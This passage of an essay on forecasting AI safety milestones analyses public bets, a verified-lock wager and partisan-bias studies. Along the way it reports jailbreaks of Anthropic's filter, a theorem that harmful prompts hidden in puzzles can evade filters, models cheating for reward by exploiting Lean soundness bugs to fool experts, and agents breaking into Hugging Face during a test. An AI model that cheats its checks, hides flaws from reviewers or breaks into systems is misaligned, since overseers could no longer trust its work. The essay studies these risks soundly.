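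Another commenter pointed out that models protected in the same way also refused harmless requests, such as how to grow roses. The commenters agreed that a solution had to leave the model useful enough for a company to release, a condition missing from the short description "solve jailbreaks."

Attackers also adapt to defences. One contributor to the discussion thought defences against single prompts looked promising and that the remaining task was to withstand attacks spread over several messages. Someone then posted a link to a tool that automated those attacks. By December 2024, Manifold traders gave the question a 4 percent chance.

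Anthropic had a similar experience a few months later. It invited outsiders to attack a filter around one of its models, and 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on all the forbidden questions. In February 2025 it opened a later version, adjusted to refuse fewer harmless requests, to the public for a week. Four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filter was still a large improvement on an unprotected model, so it could succeed as a product even though the claim that no attack works was false.

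Some safeguards may have no complete solution. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't. The theorem shows that such models exist, which doesn't mean that every filter on every real model must fail. But forecasters can't assume that enough work will produce a perfect filter.

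A safety milestone is easier to reach if it doesn't require perfect protection. One commenter on the jailbreak question suggested that companies could ban users who try to break their models, which would reduce actual misuse even if some attacks still worked. The person who wrote the question replied that people in AI safety usually reject this kind of solution because they fear that one successful jailbreak of a very capable model could be catastrophic. How soon jailbreaks count as solved therefore depends partly on how much harm a single failure could do.

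Formal verification is meant to avoid this problem by replacing a claim about every possible case with a claim that a proof exists. For example, "No movement opens the lock without the right key" is about every possible movement, but one valid proof is enough to establish it, and every extra attempt to find that proof helps. Dalrymple made a similar point about AI training in ARIA's interview. A system can pass a set of tests by exploiting their gaps, but a proof checker accepts a program only if the proof covers all cases. Rapid progress in proving theorems therefore matters for safety as well as capability.

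Once someone has made the lock, however, the claim that the physical object resists picking is again a claim about all attacks. The bet requires less, because the lock only has to survive experts' attempts by the end of 2027.

### Who attempts the work

AI developers often reach capability milestones without aiming at them. Steinhardt predicted that MMLU scores would rise mainly because of general improvements in language models, and he was right. GPT-4 set the 2023 record with no special training for the test. A company that builds a better general model to sell more subscriptions will also pass dozens of benchmarks, including some that their creators expected to last for years.

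Safety milestones usually arrive only if someone decides to pursue them. No company will produce three matching locks with a machine-checked proof as a by-product of selling a chatbot. Even a project with famous leaders and a public promise of resources can lose out to other work in the same company, as OpenAI's alignment team did.

Some safety work has paying customers and should move faster. Banks and cloud companies lose money when attackers exploit their software, so they have a reason to buy verified components. Companies that sell access to a model also want to prevent embarrassing misuse, which may help explain why attacks on safeguards now take longer.

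### Danger thresholds and warning shots

Questions about whether a model will become dangerous need separate treatment because a yes means that capability has advanced, even though forecasting sites may list them beside safety questions. One example is Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3*. ASL-3 was Anthropic's label for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous capabilities. The question resolved no, as did the two about alignment research with the same deadline. Counting all three as safety questions that resolved no would group two missed research milestones with a danger that didn't appear.

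Five months after that deadline, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI also raised its risk ratings sooner than people had expected, just as benchmark scores tend to exceed forecasts. Forecasters should therefore adjust their estimates for danger thresholds in the same direction as their capability estimates, and shouldn't use the threshold estimates as evidence about safeguards.

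Other questions are about whether a danger will cause people to act. Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* defines a warning shot as an event that compellingly demonstrates the need to take alignment more seriously, such as a catastrophic failure. The market resolves yes only if a single event directly causes several major AI organisations to shift sharply towards alignment work. Smaller incidents that gradually change attitudes don't count.

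Traders gave this a 29 percent chance in mid-2024, 16 percent in April 2025 and 18 percent in December 2025. The rise between April and December is larger than it looks, because much less time was left by December. If the event was equally likely in every remaining month, its monthly chance rose from about 1 percent to about 2 percent. The Manifold market used play money and had fewer than 70 traders, so these estimates deserve only modest weight.

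As of early October 2026, the deadline is about two weeks away, so the question can't yet resolve no. The obvious candidate for a yes is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

Whether that is enough depends on the terms. They list six organisations (OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and BAAI, a Chinese institute) and require "at least two" of them to change course, but another sentence requires "more than 2" labs to do so. Anthropic isn't on the list, so it could at most count as an additional lab. The change must also be sharp, and the same event must have caused it at each organisation.

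Earlier comments suggest reading the question strictly. When someone proposed that OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4 might qualify, another user answered that the wait continued a gradual trend, had no single cause and had not led other labs to change suddenly. A two-week pause at one company would probably fail that test too, unless other companies on the list had changed course because of the same attack. Like many safety milestones, the question therefore depends on several organisations deciding on a lasting response, whereas a dramatic technical failure can happen without any decision by the people in charge.

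### Safety work that moved faster than planned

The best evidence that safety milestones don't generally lag behind capability milestones is ARIA's change of plan. Dalrymple said in ARIA's interview that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. These gains removed the need for a large part of his safety programme. Faster capability progress brings a safety milestone closer if the project is short of skilled labour that AI can supply.

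He also expected ARIA's tools to help improve AI models. ARIA would release the tools for free, and AI companies could use them to train models to prove that programs are correct. Those models would then be better at using the tools. His 2024 prediction about jailbreaks had failed, but later results on proving whole programs correct in Lean give some support to this forecast.

Some safeguards have withstood attack. In its HACMS programme, the American defence research agency DARPA put formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles and had professional hackers attack them. According to Ammann, the components held up under sustained attack, even on a helicopter. So a safeguard that is claimed to hold against all attacks can work outside the laboratory if its designers keep the claim narrow enough. The main obstacle to wider use was the labour of writing proofs,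 which AI is now reducing.

Ammann nevertheless thinks verification is falling behind, because AI agents can now write more software in an hour than teams of people used to write in months. Her claim is compatible with Dalrymple's optimism. Verification can become much faster than in 2024 and still cover a shrinking share of the world's code, because the amount of code is growing even faster.

Whether safety work has to keep pace with capabilities depends on the milestone. For most critical software to have a proof by 2030, proofs have to be written faster than new critical code. The lock's designers need only one design, one proof and three copies, so any absolute improvement in AI's ability to prove theorems helps them. They compete with the pickers only after handing over the design, when the pickers can also use AI to search it for weaknesses.

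## What small wagers have revealed in practice

Nobody has tested whether betting changes what AI safety researchers say about their own projects. Political scientists have run a similar test on voters, paying them for correct answers to questions in which their party has a stake. In a 1988 American survey, more than 80 percent of strong Republicans said that unemployment had fallen under President Reagan, compared with about 30 percent of strong Democrats. The Democrats who answered incorrectly either believed something false or knew the truth and answered out of loyalty to their party. Someone who gives the lock a 20 percent chance out of loyalty to the research would likewise be misreporting what they believe.

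Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried to separate the two explanations with national surveys in 2004 and 2008. Each survey had five factual questions about topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to stop people looking up the answers. A randomly chosen group earned $1 per correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second. Prior and his colleagues measured bias as the share of answers that erred in favor of the respondent's party minus the share that erred against it.

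The bias was 11.5 percentage points (39.6 − 28.1) without payment and 6.1 points (34.8 − 28.7) with payment, or roughly half as much. The margin of error is wide, so the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about 10 points.

A third group in 2008 got no money, only a message in red that it was "really important" to answer accurately. The bias fell from 9.9 points to 3.4 in that group and to 3.8 in the paid group, so the message worked about as well as paying $2 an answer. This weakens the case that forecasters need to risk money. But the respondents answered the survey in private, and a request may have less effect on forecasters whose colleagues can see their answers.

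Payment and appeals reduced bias among well-informed partisans, who had been the most biased without them, but made no difference to people who knew little about politics. So incentives can only bring out knowledge that people already have. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) paid for "don't know" as well as for correct answers, and the gap between the parties' answers shrank sharply. They concluded that people often recognise their own ignorance, which suggests that some of the apparent disagreement was guesswork.

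Those questions already had answers. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) instead asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year. They ran one survey two months before the 2024 presidential election and another two months after the inauguration, with about a thousand people in each. A year later, some participants were due a fixed $4, and others were due up to $10 depending on how accurate their forecast was.

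Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, the average Democrat's inflation forecast rose from 1.7 to 11.6 percent when the presidency changed hands, while the average Republican's fell from 6.0 to −2.1 percent, a forecast of falling prices. Paying for accuracy cut the gap between the two parties' forecasts by about 70 percent and brought them closer to professionals' forecasts. The paper is preliminary, but it is the best evidence here that paying people a few dollars can change their forecasts.

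Other researchers think most of the disagreement is sincere. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, found that cheering inflated the divide only modestly, by about a third according to Rholes and Wabitsch's summary. In their follow-up, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, they asked 1,447 partisans questions about COVID-19 in July 2020. The parties' rates of correct answers differed by 29 percentage points on average. Paying $0.25 per correct answer raised accuracy by 1 point, and paying $1 raised it by 3.

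The two studies differ less in their results than in their conclusions. Payment raised the share of correct answers by about 4 points in the surveys by Prior and colleagues, and by 4 or 5 points on the follow-up's questions about subjects such as immigration and unemployment. The divide between the two sides may also have been harder to shift in the follow-up, because respondents chose a news report to read before each question and many chose one from their own side. Payment seems to remove some of the answers people give for show, though how many varies a great deal between studies, and the answers that remain are sincere but may still be wrong.

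### Two bets on progress by the end of 2025

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 about how suddenly AI would transform the world, and looked for something they could bet on. Christiano published the result in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI system built before that year's contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent.

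Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money and measured it in bits. A forecaster gains one bit over a rival by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the rival gave it. If Christiano's probability of a gold medal is taken as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as 16 percent, a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit. No gold medal would earn Christiano log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits.

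OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. But Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely, and his Brier score was 0.71 against Christiano's 0.85. Both are very poor scores for a single question. Soon after Christiano's post, a trader on Manifold pushed the probability down from 58 to 40 percent, and even 40 percent would have scored 0.36. A bet shows only which bettor was closer, and here both were further from the outcome than a crowd playing for points. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had been about as doubtful as Christiano.

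Much of the discussion was about wording. Yudkowsky and Christiano had started from an existing contest, the IMO Grand Challenge, which required the AI's code to be public before the first day. Yudkowsky objected that this rule could make a real success count as a failure, so he bet only on the technical ability. Three years later, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a new model that solved the 2024 problems would count. One side cited Yudkowsky's phrase about the capability existing by the end of 2025, and the other cited the condition that the system had to exist before the contest. Christiano settled the argument by ruling that only the 2025 Olympiad still counted.

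He had also given less than 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Commenters warned that a mechanical rule for picking the "hardest" could select a problem that was easy for machines, and he agreed that it might. His low estimate seems to have been right, since both gold-medal systems missed the sixth problem in 2025. The outcome of the bet therefore depended on which claim the two men had chosen.

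Christiano also wrote down in advance how he would change his mind, which few bettors do. If AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a very abrupt transition from 30 to 50. Writing this down makes it harder for a loser to decide afterwards that the result meant little. But he also called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky had failed to find a clean disagreement on the questions that really divided them, and when the medals came, one reader admitted to having lost track of what those questions were.

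Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu took the sceptical side of a broader bet in April 2022. They offered even odds that no more than one of seven things would happen before 2026, as listed in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*:

- AI scores above 80 percent on every subject in MMLU.
- AI scores above 90 percent on MATH.
- AI solves more than 80 percent of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark.
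- AI wins gold in the IMO Grand Challenge.
- A laboratory trains a model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices.
- A robot reliably empties a dishwasher at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The offer was more generous than it looks. If the seven events were unrelated and each had probability q, Barnett and Besiroglu would win with probability

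(1 − q)⁷ + 7 × q × (1 − q)⁶,

which falls to one half when q is about 23 percent. They could have thought each event unlikely and still have had no edge. The lock bet has the opposite structure, because Goldhaber needs every condition to hold.

Barnett later said that he had relied on other people's statements that MATH was hard when he set the thresholds. A few months after he offered the bet, a new model did far better on MATH than he expected. He then downloaded the problems and found that many were simple enough for ordinary calculation software. The old record of 6.9 percent had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already dated model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50 percent, and said that the episode had changed his view of the benchmark more than his view of AI. One of his opponents offered a second bet with a fairer test in place of MATH, but he declined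 because he didn't want to research another benchmark. He also found that he had used the wrong year's dollars in the clause on training costs.

By early 2025 he expected to lose, and traders gave him and Besiroglu an 8 percent chance of winning. He blamed timelines that were "simply too long" and his failure to notice that existing trends already implied he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. AI models passed 90 percent on MATH in 2024 and reached the Olympiad gold standard in 2025, and two such milestones were enough to lose the bet. He and Besiroglu have almost certainly lost, unless they hold their opponents to the Grand Challenge's rule about public code.

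### Bets that are still open

Barnett is on the optimistic side of another bet, with Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks people should back their opinions with money. Caplan bet that AI would not be able to pass his exams by 2029. In early 2025, traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7 percent chance of winning.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The bet lists ten tasks, including writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage, who expects more from AI, stakes ten times as much as Marcus, so he needs a 90.9 percent chance of success to break even in money terms.

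Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn have bet on whether humanity will survive until the end of 2027. An ordinary bet wouldn't work, because nobody who correctly predicted extinction could collect. They therefore followed an earlier bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, in which the optimist paid the pessimist first. In 2024 Grilo, the optimist, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 plus inflation.

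Leaving out interest, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of extinction by the deadline is 50 percent. He thought the chance would reach 50 percent slightly after the deadline, so he expected to lose a little. Grilo put the risk at about one in ten million a year. He could have earned around 5 percent a year above inflation in shares, turning €10,000 into about €12,000, so he needed only a 60 percent chance that Colbourn would repay in full. Anyone who fully trusted Colbourn to repay and put the chance of extinction below 40 percent could have accepted the same bet, so Grilo's acceptance is not evidence for a risk as low as one in ten million.

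Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the bet didn't show much about Colbourn's belief either. Doubling a sum in three years and eight months amounts to interest of about 21 percent a year above inflation. One critic suggested that Colbourn could borrow €10,000 elsewhere and repay perhaps €15,000. A bank couldn't collect after extinction either, so any long loan gives a borrower who expects extinction the same advantage as this bet, and most loans have better terms.

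Colbourn replied that banks had turned him down because his income was irregular. He said he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but might have to sell it if prices halved. He also said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger, and he thought the money would do far more good in 2024 than in 2028. Several readers worried that bets made partly for publicity make bets in general weaker evidence of what people believe.

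The arrangement depends heavily on trust. If Colbourn had locked up €20,000 to guarantee repayment, getting €10,000 early would have been of little use to him. He had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce a claim on his house. Grilo decided Colbourn's reputation was enough and expected to get about 90 percent of the benefit.

### A wager on the proof checker

A wager announced on LessWrong in 2026 bears more directly on the lock. It is between Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, and Thomas, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean for the Mathlib Initiative. They disagree about whether AI will soon fool the people who use Lean. Sometimes a checker has a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a "proof" of something false. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year of the announcement:

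- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that gets experts talking, for instance because it claims an important result.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- The proof passes Comparator, a tool that checks a submission against a trusted statement of the theorem.
- The experts need at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, either because it exploits a weakness in Lean or because its specification is subtly wrong.

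The loser pays $256 to a charity of the winner's choice. If a bettor values a dollar to his chosen charity as much as a dollar of his own, he breaks even with a 50 percent chance of winning. If he values it half as much, he needs a 67 percent chance.

Max argues that AI companies will train models heavily on proving theorems in Lean, because they want tasks that a computer can mark automatically and this one is ideal. Models trained by trial and error tend to find ways to cheat. OpenAI has already reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and Max isn't sure whether its staff found all of them by deliberately searching or whether a model came across some while trying to earn reward. His experience in computer security has also taught him not to assume that anyone can list every attack in advance.

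Thomas agrees with most of this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI to exploit them. He is betting that experts will catch the fraud quickly, because Lean lets them inspect a proof in many ways and a trick that gets past one inspection usually fails another. His example is a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. It used a malformed definition that Lean's core accepted. But if someone writes the same definition as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the core. He adds that the commands an attacker needs are distinctive enough to search for, and that experts can export a suspect proof to a file that can't run code.

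Thomas's argument is strongest for short proofs. He admits that a small trick inside a huge proof is "a completely different story", since AI can now produce millions of lines of code, and Dougherty expected the lock's proof to be enormous. Thomas also concedes that he gave less thought to errors in the statement of a theorem, the kind AI makes most often when it writes specifications.

Under the bet's terms, Thomas wins even in the worst case, where a false proof fools everyone for the whole year and nobody knows that Max was right. He also wins if AI companies keep their models' tricks secret. A victory for Thomas would therefore be only mild reassurance. Both men agree that a victory for Max would be strong evidence that Lean needs hardening before anyone relies on it to contain a hostile AI.

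### Counting the bets

With the lock, that makes seven bets.

| Bettors | Subject | Deadline | State in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | Capability | 2025 Olympiad | Yudkowsky won |
| Barnett and Besiroglu against several takers | Capability | End of 2025 | The takers have almost certainly won |
| Caplan and Barnett | Capability | 2029 | Open |
| Marcus and Brundage | Capability | End of 2027 | Open |
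| Grilo and Colbourn | Human extinction | End of 2027 | Open |
| Max and Thomas | Failure of a safeguard | 2027 | Open |
| Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber | Safety milestone | End of 2026, then end of 2027 | Open |

Seven bets are too few for statistics, and these are ones that people chose to publicise. Only two have been settled. The side that expected faster progress won both, but the Olympiad medal counted towards both, so they amount to little more than one observation.

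The bets are more informative about how bettors behave. In three of the seven, one bettor publicly moved towards the other side before the bet ended or promised to do so if they lost. These bettors were Christiano, Barnett and, in the lock bet, Goldhaber. People rarely make such concessions in ordinary arguments, and a dated bet gives others a reason to keep asking about it. The same three bets led to arguments or regrets about wording, specifically what counted as an AI "built before" a contest, how hard a benchmark was, and what it means to pick a lock. Their terms were exact by the standards of online debate, and writing them exposed problems that a vaguer forecast would have hidden, but didn't remove them all.

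Bettors are also a poor sample of informed opinion. Colbourn and Grilo hold views near opposite extremes, and most people worried about AI are between them. Christiano and Yudkowsky were much closer together, but the traders who gave an Olympiad gold 40 percent or more were outside the range between them. Max and Thomas share nearly every premise and differ only on how quickly experts would notice a fraud. So the midpoint between two bettors' beliefs can't replace a survey, and averaging Goldhaber's and Hatfield-Dodds's wouldn't give a reliable probability for the lock.

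Only the lock bet is about a safety milestone. Capability bets are easier to arrange because benchmarks come with scores and other people keep running them. For a bet on a safeguard, someone has to invent a test and then find an opponent who expects the safeguard to exist by a certain date. Of the projects Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet on, the lock is the only one known to have led to a bet.

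## An estimate for the lock, worked step by step

A forecaster judging the lock in August 2024 had evidence beyond the two bettors' opinions. Inventors had been offering unpickable locks for more than two centuries, and computer scientists had finished a few large proofs that were the first of their kind. Those cases provide some evidence about the steps the bet requires. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate for 2024, which the forecaster can then lower as time passes and no project appears. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so it matters how much the estimate changes when they do.

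### Earlier unpickable locks

Joseph Bramah patented a lock in London in 1784. From 1790 his company kept one in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument that would open it. Nobody collected until 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened it after about 51 hours of work over 16 days. He received the money after some argument about the circumstances.

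Hobbs also picked the Chubb detector lock that year. Jeremiah Chubb had produced it in 1818 for a government competition to create an unpickable lock. It jams if a picker lifts any of its levers too high, which stops the attack and lets the owner detect it.

More recent claims come from people who make videos of the machines they build. Boing Boing's *Maker attempts making an unpickable lock* (2020) described a design from the channel Stuff Made Here, whose maker planned to send it to an expert known as LockPickingLawyer. A reader replied with "Schneier's law", which holds that anyone can invent a security system so clever that they can't break it themselves. LockPickingLawyer found several easy ways to open the lock, according to Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026).

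That article is mainly about a newer lock, from the channel Works by Design. *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) explains that turning the key moves the mechanism out of a picker's reach. The maker sent copies to several lock pickers. One of them, Lock Noob, used a technique that pickers call impressioning. He put a blank brass key into the lock and turned it gently, so that the pins marked where there was too much metal. He filed those places down and tried again, and after more than an hour the lock turned.

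| Lock | When the claim began | Who opened it | How long the claim lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bramah's challenge lock | 1790 | Hobbs, 1851 | 61 years |
| Chubb's detector lock | 1818 | Hobbs, 1851 | 33 years |
| Stuff Made Here | December 2020 or earlier | LockPickingLawyer | Until an expert had a copy |
| Works by Design | April 2026 or earlier | Lock Noob, by 5 May 2026 | Probably a few weeks |

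All four claims eventually failed, but the bet only requires the lock to hold until the end of 2027, about a year after the deadline for making it. Two of the four locks survived their first year, so Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 50 percent. Using only the two recent locks would give 25 percent.

The two recent locks are probably a closer match for the bet, because their makers gave them to specialists who wanted to open them. Nobody knows how many skilled people tried Bramah's lock before Hobbs. But Hobbs needed 16 days, and DEF CON lasts a long weekend, so a lock as good as Bramah's could survive a public challenge there and win Goldhaber 10,000 dollars, even if a patient expert would have opened it later.

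The recent locks are also a test of Omohundro's suggestion to separate the part that senses the key from the part that checks it. A Hackaday reader recalled that the Stuff Made Here lock did something similar, copying the key's measurements onto intermediate pins and comparing those with the correct pattern, and LockPickingLawyer still opened it. A sound principle doesn't help much if the mechanism has simpler faults, as with the Works by Design lock, which hid its mechanism but let the pins press on the key, so an attacker could pull out the blank and read the marks.

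Lock Noob's attack would not have contradicted the theorem in Dougherty's sketch, because he had filed the blank into the right key by the time the lock turned. A useful specification therefore has to limit what an attacker can learn from failed attempts, as well as which movements open the lock. The limit on learning is much harder to state, because it covers a series of insertions and whatever the attacker does to the key between them.

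### Proofs that were the first of their kind

The lock also belongs with large verified systems that nobody had built before. One is the seL4 kernel, whose proof took about 20 person-years. Another is CompCert, a verified compiler that translates source code in the C programming language into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy, who led the work, estimated in 2009 that it had taken roughly three person-years.

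A lock project that began in the middle of 2025 would have had 18 months before the first deadline. If its proof took as much work as seL4's, the project would have needed about 13 specialists from the first day, or one or two if AI did nine-tenths of the work. With a proof the size of CompCert's, two people could have done it without AI. Nobody knows which size is right for a lock. The seL4 team could also assume that the hardware worked, but a lock project could not, because a lock is entirely hardware.

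People remember both projects because they succeeded, so a fair success rate would need a list of ambitious verification projects that includes the abandoned ones. Also, neither team had to finish by a date set in a wager.

Precedents are more encouraging about how well systems hold up once they have been proved secure or correct. Researchers at the University of Utah later tested many compilers with randomly generated programs, and the errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. In *Unhackable Cryptography?*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2019) called EverCrypt, a cryptography library with proofs of security against specific attacks, a cool project, but he objected to an article that had overhyped it, because the code wasn't "hacker-proof". Verified systems tend to hold where the proof applies, so attackers look for weaknesses elsewhere. One commenter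 quoted in *September 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* wanted to rename the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measure progress by how far researchers could shrink the assumptions. A proof about a metal lock that a lock picker can handle would depend on many assumptions.

### Multiplying the steps

Dougherty's eight steps reduce to five for the bet. Each of the five has an assumed probability of success, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

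| Step | Assumed chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes a serious attempt at a verified lock | 0.5 | 50% |
| A design with a valid proof is ready in time | 0.4 | 20% |
| A workshop makes three matching copies by the end of 2026 | 0.8 | 16% |
| Credible experts try to pick it | 0.8 | 12.8% |
| The lock survives until the end of 2027 | 0.6 | 7.7% |

The first number, a one-half chance that somebody tries to build the lock, has the least evidence behind it and is generous. The lock was one of fourteen projects on a list, Omohundro was not promising to build it, and Hatfield-Dodds was offering to bet that either nobody would try or the attempt would fail. The public bet did give people a small reason to try.

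The second is generous too. In August 2024, *Provably Safe AI* reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates in about two years, and it advised preparing for such tools instead of putting large efforts into building with existing ones. A lock team that took this advice and waited would have had the tools around August 2026, with about four months left to design the lock, prove it secure and machine three copies. A commenter thought that even with powerful AI the post's whole programme would need at least a "5-10-year Manhattan project". Omohundro replied that AI systems would do most of the work. The lock is a tiny part of that programme, so 0.4 is possible for a team that starts early but too high for one that waits.

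The two recent locks support the third and fourth numbers. Both makers turned a design into a working lock, Works by Design had several copies to give away, and well-known pickers were happy to attack them. Those two numbers could reasonably be 0.9. The last number, 0.6, is a little above the 50 percent from the four historical locks because the proof rules out ordinary attacks.

The same table gives the chance of every result of the bet:

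- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 because no lock qualifies: 84 percent.
- Somebody picks the lock in time, and Hatfield-Dodds wins: 5.1 percent.
- Three copies exist but no credible expert tries to pick one, and the bet ends neutral: 3.2 percent.
- Goldhaber wins: 7.7 percent.

Most of Goldhaber's risk therefore comes before anyone tries to pick the lock. With these figures he loses about 139 dollars on average, counting his charitable donation in the neutral case as a loss.

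Goldhaber might have been able to get a better bet. When Hatfield-Dodds made his offer, he said he was also happy to discuss making it conditional on a registered attempt, so that the bet would lapse if nobody tried. That condition removes the first step, and the product of the other four is 15.4 percent. If someone had then registered an attempt, Goldhaber would have gained about 720 dollars on average at the same stakes. The terms they agreed don't include the condition, so he took on the risk that nobody would try.

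The five assumed probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.60, meaning that five steps at 0.60 each would give the same product, 7.7 percent. To reach 20 percent, the mean would have to be about 0.72, since 0.72 to the fifth power is about 0.19. Raising the mean by 0.12 more than doubles the result because the difference compounds over five steps.

The running total is 20 percent after the second step. Someone who says there is a 20 percent chance of "a provably unpickable lock by 2027" may be thinking of a finished design with a proof. On these assumptions, 20 percent is right for the design but more than twice the estimate for the bet.

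### How much each assumption matters

The results below come from changing one of the five inputs at a time. The low and high values are also assumptions, chosen to cover what an informed person might have believed in 2024.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt | 0.2 | 3.1% | 0.8 | 12.3% |
| Verified design in time | 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.7 | 13.4% |
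| Three copies | 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.95 | 9.1% |
| Experts try to pick it | 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.95 | 9.1% |
| Survives | 0.3 | 3.8% | 0.9 | 11.5% |

The first two inputs affect the estimate most and have the weakest evidence. Spending an afternoon asking who intended to build a lock would have improved the forecast more than spending a week studying how pickers work.

Changing any one input leaves the estimate below 20 percent. Even if any serious attempt were certain to produce a design with a valid proof, the estimate would be only 19.2 percent. Setting all five inputs to their high values gives 45 percent, and setting them all to their low values gives 0.15 percent. These extremes are unlikely if the errors in the inputs are unrelated, because some inputs would be too high and others too low. They are quite possible if the same misjudgement affects all five.

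Suppose also that two teams made serious attempts, each with an independent 0.4 chance of producing a verified design. At least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, and the estimate would rise to 12.3 percent. But a forecaster who doubts that even one team will start shouldn't raise the estimate much for the possibility of a second.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities is correct, even for closely related steps, if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. It is a mistake to estimate each step in isolation and multiply the results, because that treats the steps as unrelated. For example, a team with money and good engineers is more likely both to finish the proof and to make good copies.

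To see how large the error can be, suppose two situations are equally likely in 2024. In the favourable one, AI tools improve quickly and a funder likes the project. In the unfavourable one, neither happens. All the figures are assumptions, and each step's average is the same as before.

| Step | Favourable | Unfavourable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Verified design in time | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
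| Three copies | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Experts try to pick it | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Survives | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All five | 40.4% | 0.3% | 20.4% |

The average probability of each step hasn't changed, but the chance of completing all five has risen from 7.7 to 20.4 percent. Nearly all the successes happen in the favourable situation, where every step is more likely to succeed. Learning that somebody has made a serious attempt therefore raises the estimated chance of the remaining steps, because it suggests that the situation is favourable. In this model, the chance of a verified design given an attempt is 0.58 instead of 0.4.

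Someone who said 20 percent in 2024 may have believed that money, talent and better tools would arrive together or not at all, so the estimate wasn't necessarily an arithmetic mistake.

Dependence can also lower the estimate. The quickest way to finish a proof before a deadline is to simplify the physics, for example by treating the metal as rigid and the pins as identical, but a lock with that kind of proof is easier to pick. If hurrying cut the lock's chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.3, the estimate would fall to 3.8 percent. A more tempting prize would also lower the estimate, because it would attract more experts and give each a reason to keep trying.

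For 2024, about 8 percent is a reasonable central estimate, and 20 percent is near the top of the range the evidence supports. The central estimate is just below the probability at which Goldhaber breaks even, but the inputs are far too rough to show that he was wrong to accept the bet.

### What six quiet months should do to the estimate

Goldhaber's own estimate fell below 10 percent after about six months in which no project of the kind he expected had begun. Two ways of calculating how much such a period should lower the estimate give very different answers.

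One is to assume that the lock is equally likely to arrive in any month. If the total chance over T months is P, then after t months without a lock the remaining chance is

1 − (1 − P)^((T − t)/T).

From August 2024 to December 2026 is 28 months. A 20 percent chance spread evenly over that period is about 0.8 percent a month, and after six months without a lock, the chance of one by the deadline has fallen only to 16 percent. A constant monthly chance would suit an event that comes without warning, such as an earthquake, but there would be plenty of warning of a lock because somebody has to hire people, write a library and visit a workshop first.

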